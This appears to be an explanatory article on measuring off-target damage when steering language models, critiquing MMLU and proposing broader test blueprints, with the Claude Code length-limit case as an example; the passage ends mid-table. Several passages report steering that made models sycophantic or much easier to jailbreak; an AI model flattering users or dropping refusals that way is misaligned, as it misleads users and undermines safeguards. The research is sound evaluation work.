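# Which capability measures detect subtle damage from steering a language model at inference time

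## What steering does and how its cost is usually checked

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can steer by writing an instruction into the model's prompt or by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The change the developer wants is the target effect. Any other change is an off-target effect, which counts as damage if it makes the output worse for its purpose. Researchers look for damage by comparing the steered model with an unsteered baseline, which is the same model run on the same inputs without the intervention. Very often they use MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, for this comparison.

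### A length limit in Claude Code

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a change to its programming assistant, Claude Code, that did damage its tests had missed. Anthropic had added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The line was for Claude Opus 4.7, a forthcoming model that tended to write at length. It told the model to limit text between tool calls (its calls to outside programs) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression on any evaluation in the set.

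Users were by then complaining that Claude Code had got worse. During the investigation, Anthropic took lines out of the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the length limit on April 20. The company did not name the evaluation or say whether the drop was three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score.

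The case against the length limit rests on the comparison with and without the line, because the complaints are poor evidence. Anthropic was already looking into them in early March, about six weeks before the line shipped, and two other changes had affected users in the meantime, neither of them an instruction meant to alter the model's style. On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It was deliberately giving up some quality for speed, and it reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.

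### Adding a vector to the activations

An instruction steers from outside. Activation steering works on the model's internal computation, which takes a little explaining.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each layer of the model then updates these lists in turn, using information from other tokens, so that the list for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Braun (2025) ran the experiments in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* on Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

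Some traits of a text, such as its sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers: the further an activation lies along the direction, the stronger the trait. Braun considers it almost certainly false that all traits work this way, but finds plenty of evidence that some do. Activation steering exploits those. At a chosen layer it adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activation:

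h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h' is what the next layer receives. If activations had only three numbers, with h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and v = (0.2, 0.1, 0), a strength of 2 would give h' = (0.9, −0.8, 2.0). A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When a sycophancy vector was added at α = 2, the model called this a great idea, and at α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet.

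The vector comes from contrasting examples. Braun describes a question that offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. He runs the model on it twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. At the position of that letter he records both activations and subtracts the second from the first. Averaging over many such pairs gives

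v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where N is the number of pairs, xᵢ a question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ the answer that does not, and a(·) the recorded activation. Within a pair the question is the same, so whatever the model represents about its topic largely cancels. Averaging over pairs (Braun used 250 for each vector) reduces the noise that remains.

Other methods start from longer texts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had the model write honest and dishonest replies to 50 scenarios, trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and used the direction that separated them as the steering vector. They scaled the vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two sets. Other researchers call α a multiplier, a coefficient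 or a steering factor, and they scale their vectors differently, so a strength of 5 in one paper is not directly comparable to a strength of 5 in another.

Braun offers two hypotheses for why adding v could change more than the target. Directions for different traits may overlap, so that moving the activation along one also moves it along the other. A large push may also produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, which would lower the quality of the text. Both risks grow with α.

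### Features, prompts and token positions

Feature steering uses the same addition but finds its direction without contrasting examples. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations, which takes a great deal of computing. The autoencoder yields a large dictionary of directions, or features, many of which are active in recognisable contexts, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied the strength of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers label a feature by the texts in which it is active, so the label may not describe the effect of turning it up. In that study, turning up the feature labelled "gender bias awareness" also raised the measured age bias.

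Prompt steering uses text instead of a vector. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had a language model turn each target concept into a short text, which they placed before the user's request. The added tokens influence the activations of all later tokens through the model's ordinary computation. An instruction such as "be brief" can't be multiplied by 1.3 to strengthen it, as a vector can, although including a number in the instruction, such as a limit of 100 words, gives some of the same control.

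Steering also requires choosing which tokens to edit. Herbster and colleagues' methods can steer either every token, including the prompt, or only the tokens the model writes. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. Anthropic steered features across the whole exchange and listed this as a weakness, since it may change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers.

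The choice of which tokens to steer can decide the result of a knowledge test. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares a new feature-based method with older ones on MMLU. When the steering touched only the last token of the prompt, the new method and its competitors scored about the same. When it touched every token, the best competing settings collapsed and produced fragments of web addresses. A test can also understate the damage when steering begins only with the written answer. If the tester takes the model's choice of letter straight after the prompt, the steering has had hardly any tokens to act on. A measurement of damage therefore applies only to the operating point tested, meaning that combination of layer, strength and token positions.

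### MMLU as the usual check

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure how much language models had learned from their training text. The test has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice material for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In a typical professional medicine question, a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery in which surgeons tied off several vessels in his neck, and the test-taker must pick the damaged vessel that explains the finding. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, scored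 43.9%.

They knew that other researchers wanted tests of written language, but they chose multiple choice because written text is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric, whereas correct letter answers are easy to count. This was sensible for comparing models across subjects, but it meant that the test did not measure whether a model could write an explanation, keep to a source or strike a suitable tone.

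People who steer models have used MMLU for the same convenience. Panickssery and colleagues checked for adverse effects with 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. They cut each question to two answer options, measured the average probability of the correct one, and concluded that their steering did not significantly affect performance. Anthropic's feature-steering researchers used MMLU accuracy "as a proxy for model capabilities", partly because the company already reported it for its models. Precedent then became another reason to use MMLU. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,000 MMLU questions to check general capability after steering, "following previous work", and presents the resulting curve as a sign that capability was preserved.

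MMLU also takes little compute to run. Yang and colleagues steered models towards 500 different concepts and ran MMLU for all of them, but used only 50 for the mathematics, instruction-following and jailbreak tests. By 2025 developers had partly replaced MMLU with harder tests for ranking new models, but a steering study compares the same model with and without steering, for which MMLU still looks adequate.

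Many steering researchers doubt that the usual checks are adequate. Some who had tested steering vectors closely complained that many papers don't measure degradation, or measure it in ways that understate it. They asked for small versions of several common benchmarks and a check on how well the steered model still predicts good text. About two years later, similar complaints persist. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual practice as checking a few hand-picked metrics after steering has been applied. Yang and colleagues found existing evaluations fragmentary. AxBench, a well-known benchmark, covers side effects only in fluency and instruction following, while FaithSteer-BENCH leaves out language quality and safety. Herbster and colleagues note that researchers who steer models for safety often measure refusals and harmful answers but not whether the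 text is still coherent.

Steering can also cause serious harm of another kind while capability scores stay level. Goyal (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. The steering left general abilities intact but made the models much easier to jailbreak (trick into answering requests they should refuse). MMLU can still reveal large losses. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), feature steering cut one model's MMLU accuracy from 66% to 46%. Smaller damage, or damage outside what MMLU tests, is harder to detect, which makes a level score hard to interpret.

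### Four terms from psychometrics

Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has a vocabulary for that difficulty.

A construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from performance. One construct is completeness, which is whether an answer includes everything the user needed. It differs from knowledge, because an answer may leave out a fact that the model could give if asked directly.

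An item is one question or task in a test. The thyroid question is an item in MMLU. In a test of coding quality, an item might be a faulty program to repair.

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Anthropic's feature-steering researchers estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers to each question, and their accuracy curves fluctuated even near a steering factor of zero, where there was little or no steering. They acknowledged that this noise limited their ability to detect subtle effects.

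Validity is whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. An unchanged MMLU score is fair evidence that a steered model still picks correct options about as often as before. A tester would need further evidence linking MMLU scores to faithfulness before treating the same score as proof that the model's summaries remain faithful to their sources. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged a similar limitation of its own study, that static multiple-choice tests capture only narrow aspects of performance.

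The Claude Code case has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps none of the original evaluations measured the part of coding quality that the length limit harmed, so their unchanged scores were not valid evidence about it. Or one of them did measure it, but was too noisy to detect a loss of around 3%. Anthropic's account does not show which explanation is correct. The first would call for new kinds of test, while the second would call for more items or repeated runs of the existing tests.

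## Listing what could get worse before choosing a test

Anthropic's evaluations may have missed the damage in Claude Code because none of them measured what the length limit harmed. That would be a gap in coverage, meaning the share of possible damage that a set of measures samples. Before running any tests, a tester can look for gaps by listing what the steering might harm and checking which tests could show it. People who write school and professional exams do something similar, for reasons that also apply to language models.

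### Messick's two threats

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick described two threats to the validity of a test score. A test can sample too little of the construct it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), as when a driving test is held in an empty car park with no traffic. Scores can also partly reflect something else (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a driving theory test written in difficult English partly measures reading.

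Both threats apply when the test-taker is a language model. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives as an example of undersampling a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem and so leaves out most of morality. Lin also describes an experiment in which researchers changed the option labels in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed, so the scores had partly reflected the labels.

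Underrepresentation hides damage to a steered model because the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. Irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something other than that ability, can either hide damage or make it appear where there is none. For example, if steering makes a model write "probably the second one" where the scoring program expects the letter B, the knowledge score falls even though the model picked the right answer.

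### A blueprint for a concise support assistant

To guard against underrepresentation, educational testers draw up a blueprint before they write any items, a table that divides the construct into parts and sets the number of items for each. A biology teacher who spent half the course on cells and a quarter each on genetics and ecology might write a 40-item exam with 20 items on cells and 10 on each of the other topics. Many blueprints have a second dimension for what the student has to do, such as recall a fact or interpret an experiment, so that the 20 items on cells can't all test definitions. Without a blueprint, testers may be tempted to write whatever is easiest to mark.

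Suppose an online kitchen appliance shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. The system prompt contains the shop's help pages and its returns policy, which gives customers 30 days from delivery and requires them to write a return code on the parcel and pay the postage unless the item is faulty. Customers find the replies too long, so the developer adds a conciseness vector to the model's activations. The target effect is a shorter reply that still solves the customer's problem. The blueprint lists what else might change.

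| What could get worse | Visible sign of damage | Could a knowledge test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The assistant tells a customer that a bowl with a metal rim is safe in a microwave | Yes, if the loss is large enough |
| Reasoning | It miscounts the days since delivery and turns down a valid return | Partly, since some items need calculation |
| Instruction following | It writes a paragraph for a customer who asked for numbered steps | Hardly, since the only instruction is to pick an option |
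| Completeness | It explains how to post a kettle back but omits the return code | No |
| Faithfulness to a source | It gives customers 60 days where the policy gives 30 | No, since the items do not include the policy |
| Tone | It tells a customer whose second kettle also arrived broken, "Send it back." | No |
| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | It promises a delivery date that the order record leaves open | Partly, through the probabilities the model gives to the options |
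| Refusals | It won't explain how to clean a blender blade, or it gives out another customer's address | No |
| Behaviour over many turns | It asks for an order number that the customer gave three messages earlier | No, since each item is a single question |

The rows overlap. For example, the reply "Send it back." is curt and omits the return code. The overlap does little harm as long as every sign of damage fits in at least one row. Listing the signs in advance makes the developer decide what a concise reply should still include. A developer who reads the outputs first may be tempted to treat a missing return code as part of the intended brevity.

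The rows can have different numbers of items, with more where damage is likely or would be serious. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* gives some evidence about which damage is likely. It listed 67 behaviours and steered three open-weight models towards about 50 of them, one at a time. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) then rated the replies on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Steering towards one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other in 33% to 50% of pairs. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007.

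One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects: a model's initiative and the depth of its explanations both rose when steering made it more elaborate and fell when steering made it terse. Differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the effects. A conciseness vector is therefore likely to reduce the help that customers didn't know to ask for, so the shop should give completeness the most items. The evidence depends heavily on judge models, though. A second judge agreed closely with the first, but human raters who didn't know which replies were steered reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen selected behaviours.

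Similarity in direction between steering vectors predicts side effects too weakly to be used to shorten the list. The same researchers tested several measures of similarity, and the best explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two traits often affect each other differently. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any measure of similarity gives the same number for both effects. The researchers' own forecasting method, which needs only unsteered text, did better. Among the effects it predicted to be strongest, it correctly predicted whether the trait would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. That is accurate enough to help decide which rows to test first, but not to justify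 deleting any.

Tone also belongs near the top of the list, because models tend to change it without being told to. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes models that were told only to make text harder to read but also made it more formal. Similarly, an instruction to be brief might make replies colder.

### Qualities that moved while reasoning stayed level

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that steering changes qualities that the usual check doesn't cover. It sorts 17 datasets into seven groups: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviours, epistemic integrity (such as resisting common misconceptions) and normative judgment (moral and political questions). The social behaviours include sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and attempts to prolong the conversation.

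They took three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and steered them in five ways towards each of several goals. One goal was to make the models answer harmful requests. The others were to reduce hallucination and social bias. After each intervention, Siu and colleagues also ran the datasets that had nothing to do with the goal, and summarised the changes in a number they call entanglement:

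entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Here n is the number of datasets outside the target group, y is the unsteered model's score on one of them and y′ is the steered model's score. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If four scores change by 0, 0, +6 and −6 points, their average change is zero but the entanglement is √18, or about 4.2. Entanglement counts gains as much as losses, so a tester has to look at the separate scores to find the damage.

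Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% whichever goal the researchers steered towards. Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models, and the worst single loss in social behaviours reached 76%. Some changes would have been hard to predict. For example, steering against hallucination shifted political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another. A developer who had run only the two reasoning datasets, which are multiple-choice tests much like MMLU, would have concluded that little had changed.

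Some design choices probably made reasoning look more stable than it was. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions in a single token, so they could not work through a problem in writing. Siu and colleagues also discarded steering directions that noticeably altered the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this screen, entanglement rose in most cases, often to more than double. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, compared with 448 and 500 for the reasoning tests, so noise may also explain part of the contrast between them, though it could not produce a loss of 76%.

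Irrelevant variance was also a problem in the study. For most multiple-choice datasets, a program searched the model's output for the correct option, so a model got no credit if it wrote anything else. Siu and colleagues defend this as a realistic test, since an unusable answer is a failure in practice. But on the political questions, the models gave so many invalid answers that this method would have counted changes in format as changes in opinion. For those questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed options instead.

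Replies to other questions stopped at 64 tokens, about 50 English words. That is enough to detect flattery but rarely enough to judge whether a set of instructions is complete, so the study has little relevance to the shop's most important row. It is more relevant to refusals, where its results are consistent with other work. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering towards traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness, could make models much easier to jailbreak.

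A tester can also miss damage in a row they do measure, if the score combines different kinds of output. In the workshop study *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. In fine-tuned models, which have had further training, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, but the aggregate bias scores did not show this.

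Suppose, for example, that of 100 outputs, 40 express a stereotype, 40 contradict it and 20 are unrelated to it. Steering removes the unrelated ones and leaves 50 of each of the others. A score that counts only the contradicting outputs rises from 40 to 50, which looks like progress even though the stereotyped outputs have risen just as much. The shop should likewise count wrongful refusals and wrongful disclosures separately, because one could replace the other without changing the total number of errors.

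### Warm models with level benchmark scores

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives a clearer example of a style change that standard tests mostly missed, although its main result is about changing models' weights, not steering. The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping its meaning, and trained five models on the rewrites. They then asked the original and warm models factual questions as user messages.

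The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. MMLU therefore detected damage in only one of the five models, although the written answers got worse in all of them.

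The subject matter alone can't explain this difference, since MMLU also has questions from medical exams. The setting differed, because the factual tests had the models write free-form replies to a user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth changed how the models balanced accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation, but they leave open which features of a task trigger the change. So even the shop's knowledge row needs some questions in the form customers would use.

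To check whether training itself was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. A concise style therefore need not make a model less accurate, though the study did not measure whether the short answers left out anything useful. The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt without any training, which does count as steering. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with warmth training. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, on questions in which the user also stated a mistaken belief.

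### Adding the conditions of use

The damage depended on what else the user wrote. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap between the models trained to be warm and the originals grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. A test set of only neutral questions would have understated the problem.

Steering can also do more damage when the user writes in a language other than English. Yang and colleagues applied steering methods to a small model in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For most methods, the target effect was about as strong in the other languages as in English. However, responses lost more relevance to the request with 11 of 13 methods and more fluency with 9 of 13. Prompt steering caused one of the smallest losses of relevance, but that loss also grew, from 0.11 in English to 0.20 in the other languages on a scale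 from 0 to 2.

These findings suggest adding a second dimension to the shop's blueprint, as in exam blueprints, for the conditions under which the assistant must perform. Four conditions would be a reasonable start: a neutral question, a question from an angry customer, one from a customer who wrongly believes that returns are open for 60 days, and one in Spanish. With nine rows, that makes 36 cells, but the developer need not fill them all. Knowledge may need few items from angry customers, while tone needs many. Readers of the results can then see from the empty cells which combinations the developer chose not to test.

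### The objection that no list is complete

A list includes only the side effects that someone thought of, and the most troublesome ones may be missing. The published lists support this concern. Siu and colleagues began with seven groups of behaviour, and a later version of *SteeringSafety* has nine. Yang and colleagues designed a suite of 15 metrics to be broader than earlier benchmarks, but none of the metrics scores completeness, tone or behaviour over many turns.

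One response is to compare outputs without deciding beforehand what to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to do this. The method groups a large collection of prompts by topic and has the original and altered models answer each prompt. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference between the two models, in plain words. A second language model then scores how well new answers fit that description, without being told which model wrote each one. The difference counts as real if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of differences tested.

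Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds known changes by instructing a model to adopt a persona, a form of prompt steering. They ran the test four times for each of 36 personas and looked only at prompts written for other personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts led to a correct description of the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. The method also appears to distinguish large changes from small ones. On one set of prompts, it confirmed about 108 of 135 proposed differences for a model retrained on long reasoning traces, but only about 41 for a model in which researchers had edited particular facts.

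This was easier than finding subtle damage, because the researchers had picked personas that show up clearly in text. A conciseness vector also makes the task harder because the most obvious difference in almost every pair will be length, which the developer already knows about. The shop could ask for differences other than length, or compare the steered replies with equally short unsteered ones. It would also need suitable prompts, since no comparison will reveal a missing return code if none of the prompts is about a return. The method only describes differences, so a person still has to decide whether "offers fewer suggestions" is damage.

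User reports can reveal damage that testing misses, because customers bring problems that no tester would invent. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality over concerns that it had become sycophantic, and complaints prompted the investigation of Claude Code. But users rarely see the unsteered reply to the same question, so they can't tell what the steering changed. They also notice some kinds of damage much more readily than others. A customer will complain at once about a rude answer, but one who was never told about the return code has no reason to complain about the answer and may blame the warehouse when the refund doesn't arrive. The shop should look at returns that went wrong as well as at complaints about the assistant. When either reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can add a row for it, write test items that would show it, and run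 them with the steering on and off.

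## What a multiple-choice knowledge test can and cannot register

A knowledge test could clearly show damage in only one row of the shop's blueprint, the knowledge row, and only if the loss was large. This is because of how testers usually mark the answers.

### From a question to a score

Most testers mark MMLU by logit scoring, in which the model never writes an answer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes the procedure. The tester gives the model a few solved examples, then a question with four lettered options. The model processes this prompt once and computes a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. The tester keeps only the logits of A, B, C and D and turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

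P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over the four letters. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the test score is the average over all items.

Take the thyroid question from MMLU and suppose that C is correct. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Logit, unsteered | Probability, unsteered | Logit, steered | Probability, steered |
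|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 0.30 |
| **C** | 5.0 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.10 |

Steering has cut the probability of the correct answer, C, from 0.80 to 0.45, and its lead over B from 2.1 logits to 0.4. C is still the most probable answer, so the item scores 1 both with and without steering. This is the first kind of damage that logit scoring misses. The loss could matter in practice, because deployed models often sample words in proportion to their probabilities. A model that sampled its letter this way would go from answering wrongly 20% of the time to 55%.

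A tester can recover this information by averaging the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct letters. Panickssery and colleagues used this measure to test contrastive activation addition, their method of averaging paired differences. Their check helped establish MMLU as a test for side effects. On their two-option questions, unsteered Llama 2 13B Chat gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With vectors for seven behaviours, each added once and subtracted once, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65.

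The paper reports no significant effect in this range, but the range is large compared with the model's margin over guessing. With two options, guessing would average 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector removed 0.06, nearly half of that margin. Subtraction lowered the average for six of the seven behaviours. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) cite the same paper as one example of steering that lowers capability benchmark scores by 2–4%.

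The average probability of the correct answer can fall even when the model has lost no knowledge. If steering halved all four logits, the model would rank the options in the same order but with less confidence, so the average would fall. Accuracy would not change, so a tester should report both measures.

### Damage that appears only in writing

The second limitation is that the model answers with a single letter, so the test can't detect faults in longer writing, such as instructions that leave out the return code, a paragraph repeated three times or a reply that drifts from kettles to toasters. A 100-word limit, like the one in Claude Code, also wouldn't shorten a one-letter answer.

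Logit scoring can hide a failure to answer, because it compares the four answer letters only with each other and doesn't measure how likely the model was to write any of them. If the correct answer is C, a steered model that would have begun its reply with a stray greeting is still marked correct as long as it ranks C above A, B and D.

Panickssery and colleagues capped their steering strengths because larger ones made open-ended answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. They report MMLU only at strengths of 1 and −1.

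*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how much written answers can deteriorate when multiple-choice tests are used to choose the steering strength. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, he chose the strength that had the largest effect on the target behaviour without appearing to lower the score on any of three tests by more than a set number of points. The tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a described event.

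Using the strengths chosen under a three-point limit, Raj had the models write answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Some answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, did not end even when he allowed 4,096 tokens. The model failed to stop on 7 of the 24 prompts when steered away from refusing, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Any user would notice this failure at once, but a multiple-choice test can't show it because only a single letter is scored.

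### Steering that starts after the letter

Third, a multiple-choice test scored from logits can't detect damage from methods that steer only the tokens the model writes. The score depends on the probabilities for the first written token, which is the answer letter, and the model computes those probabilities from its activations on the prompt. These methods leave the prompt activations unchanged, so the score is the same as the unsteered model's at any steering strength α.

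Many studies avoid this problem, some by design. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* adds its vector at the last token of the prompt, where it also reads the answer letters. Raj starts steering at the boundary between the prompt and the answer. Panickssery and colleagues steer only after the user's prompt, but their MMLU scores changed, so the vector must have reached at least one position before the letter. Instructions in a system prompt also avoid the problem, because the model reads them before the question.

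A tester can check whether steering affected the answers by saving the probabilities of the four answer choices for every item, with and without steering. If the two sets match on every item, apart from rounding, steering had no effect on the answers, and the unchanged score is no evidence about damage.

The exception is a test that scores answers of several tokens. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give the usual formula:

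s(y) = (1/K) Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The tester feeds each listed answer to the model, averages the log probabilities of its tokens, and picks the answer with the highest average. If steering applies only to the reply, it can't change the first token's log probability, which depends only on the prompt. Each later token's log probability also depends on the answer tokens before it, so steering can change it if the software treats those tokens as part of the reply. In a four-token answer, three of the four log probabilities can change.

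Raj scores HellaSwag in this way and MMLU by single letters. If someone ran both tests while steering only written tokens, the MMLU score would not change at all, while the HellaSwag score could fall. A tester who overlooked the difference in scoring might conclude that steering had harmed the model's common sense but spared its knowledge.

### Letting the model reason before it answers

A tester can also let the model reason in writing about the same questions before giving a letter, which a program then extracts. Steering then acts on every token of the reasoning, which removes the third blind spot. The second becomes smaller, since a model that rambles without reaching an answer scores 0. A right letter still counts as correct even if the reasoning was incomplete or unpleasant to read.

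Written reasoning can also magnify small losses in accuracy. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the unsteered model gets each step right 99% of the time, it solves 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of such problems. If steering lowers the success rate per step to 97%, the model solves 0.97¹⁰, or about 73.7%. A two-point loss per step lowers the final score by about 17 points. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, which would reduce the effect.

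Raj's results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. He chose steering strengths that protected scores on the three multiple-choice tests, then gave the models 64 problems from GSM8K, for which they wrote out solutions. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. However, with only 64 problems, each is worth about 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall. GSM8K also covers a different subject from MMLU, so harm to arithmetic itself could explain part of the loss.

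Jafari and colleagues used only logit scoring. They turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode and caution that their scores do not reflect chain-of-thought generation, in which a model writes out its reasoning. Neither study tested the same steered model on the same questions with both logit scoring and written reasoning, so the studies don't show how much damage logit scoring misses on MMLU.

Written reasoning takes more computation because the model needs another pass for every token, so a 300-token solution takes roughly 300 times as many passes as a single letter. Random sampling also adds noise, and the extraction program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. The scoring method should match how the model will be used. The shop's assistant writes its replies, so its developer should let it write during the test. Logit scoring suits a spam filter that compares the probabilities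 of two labels.

### The guessing floor and the easy items

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. Suppose it knows a proportion p of the answers and guesses the rest among k options. Its expected score is

score = p + (1 − p)/k

If a model knows a fraction p = 0.60 of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its expected score is 0.70. If steering lowers p to 0.56, the score falls only to 0.67, because lucky guesses offset a quarter of the loss. They would offset half of it with two options and a tenth with ten. Real knowledge is not all or nothing, as this calculation assumes, but the calculation shows why the number of options matters.

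When p is zero, the score is at the guessing floor of 1/k, and further damage can't lower it except by chance or through a consistent preference for wrong answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 26.45% before steering, close to the floor of 25%, whereas the base version scored 76.25%. Further training is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. The instruct model may have been about to write something other than a bare letter, in which case the four logits meant little. Steering moved its score by less than one point in either direction, and the paper counts it among nine models that lost less than a point, although its score had little room to fall.

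One remedy is to offer more answer options, which lowers the score expected from guessing. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes a check that used both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where guessing scores about 10%. The harder questions partly offset the gain, since a small model may know so few of the answers that it still scores close to chance.

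Very easy items cause the opposite problem. In the thyroid example, steering reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.7 logits. That reduction would make the model miss an item with a lead of 1, but would still leave a lead of 3.3 on an item that started at 5. If a model answers most items with wide leads, steering may disrupt it considerably without changing its accuracy. In the moral-foundations study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct started at 79.10% accuracy and never moved by more than 0.40 points, even at twice the main steering strength. Accuracy alone can't show whether steering barely disturbed the model or the leads were too wide to overcome, which is one reason to choose items by difficulty.

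### MMLU as a side-effect check in 2026

Three studies from 2026 show how differently researchers run the same check. The table sets them beside the early example of contrastive activation addition.

| Study | MMLU items | Score before steering | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | 570, with two options | 0.63 (average probability) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
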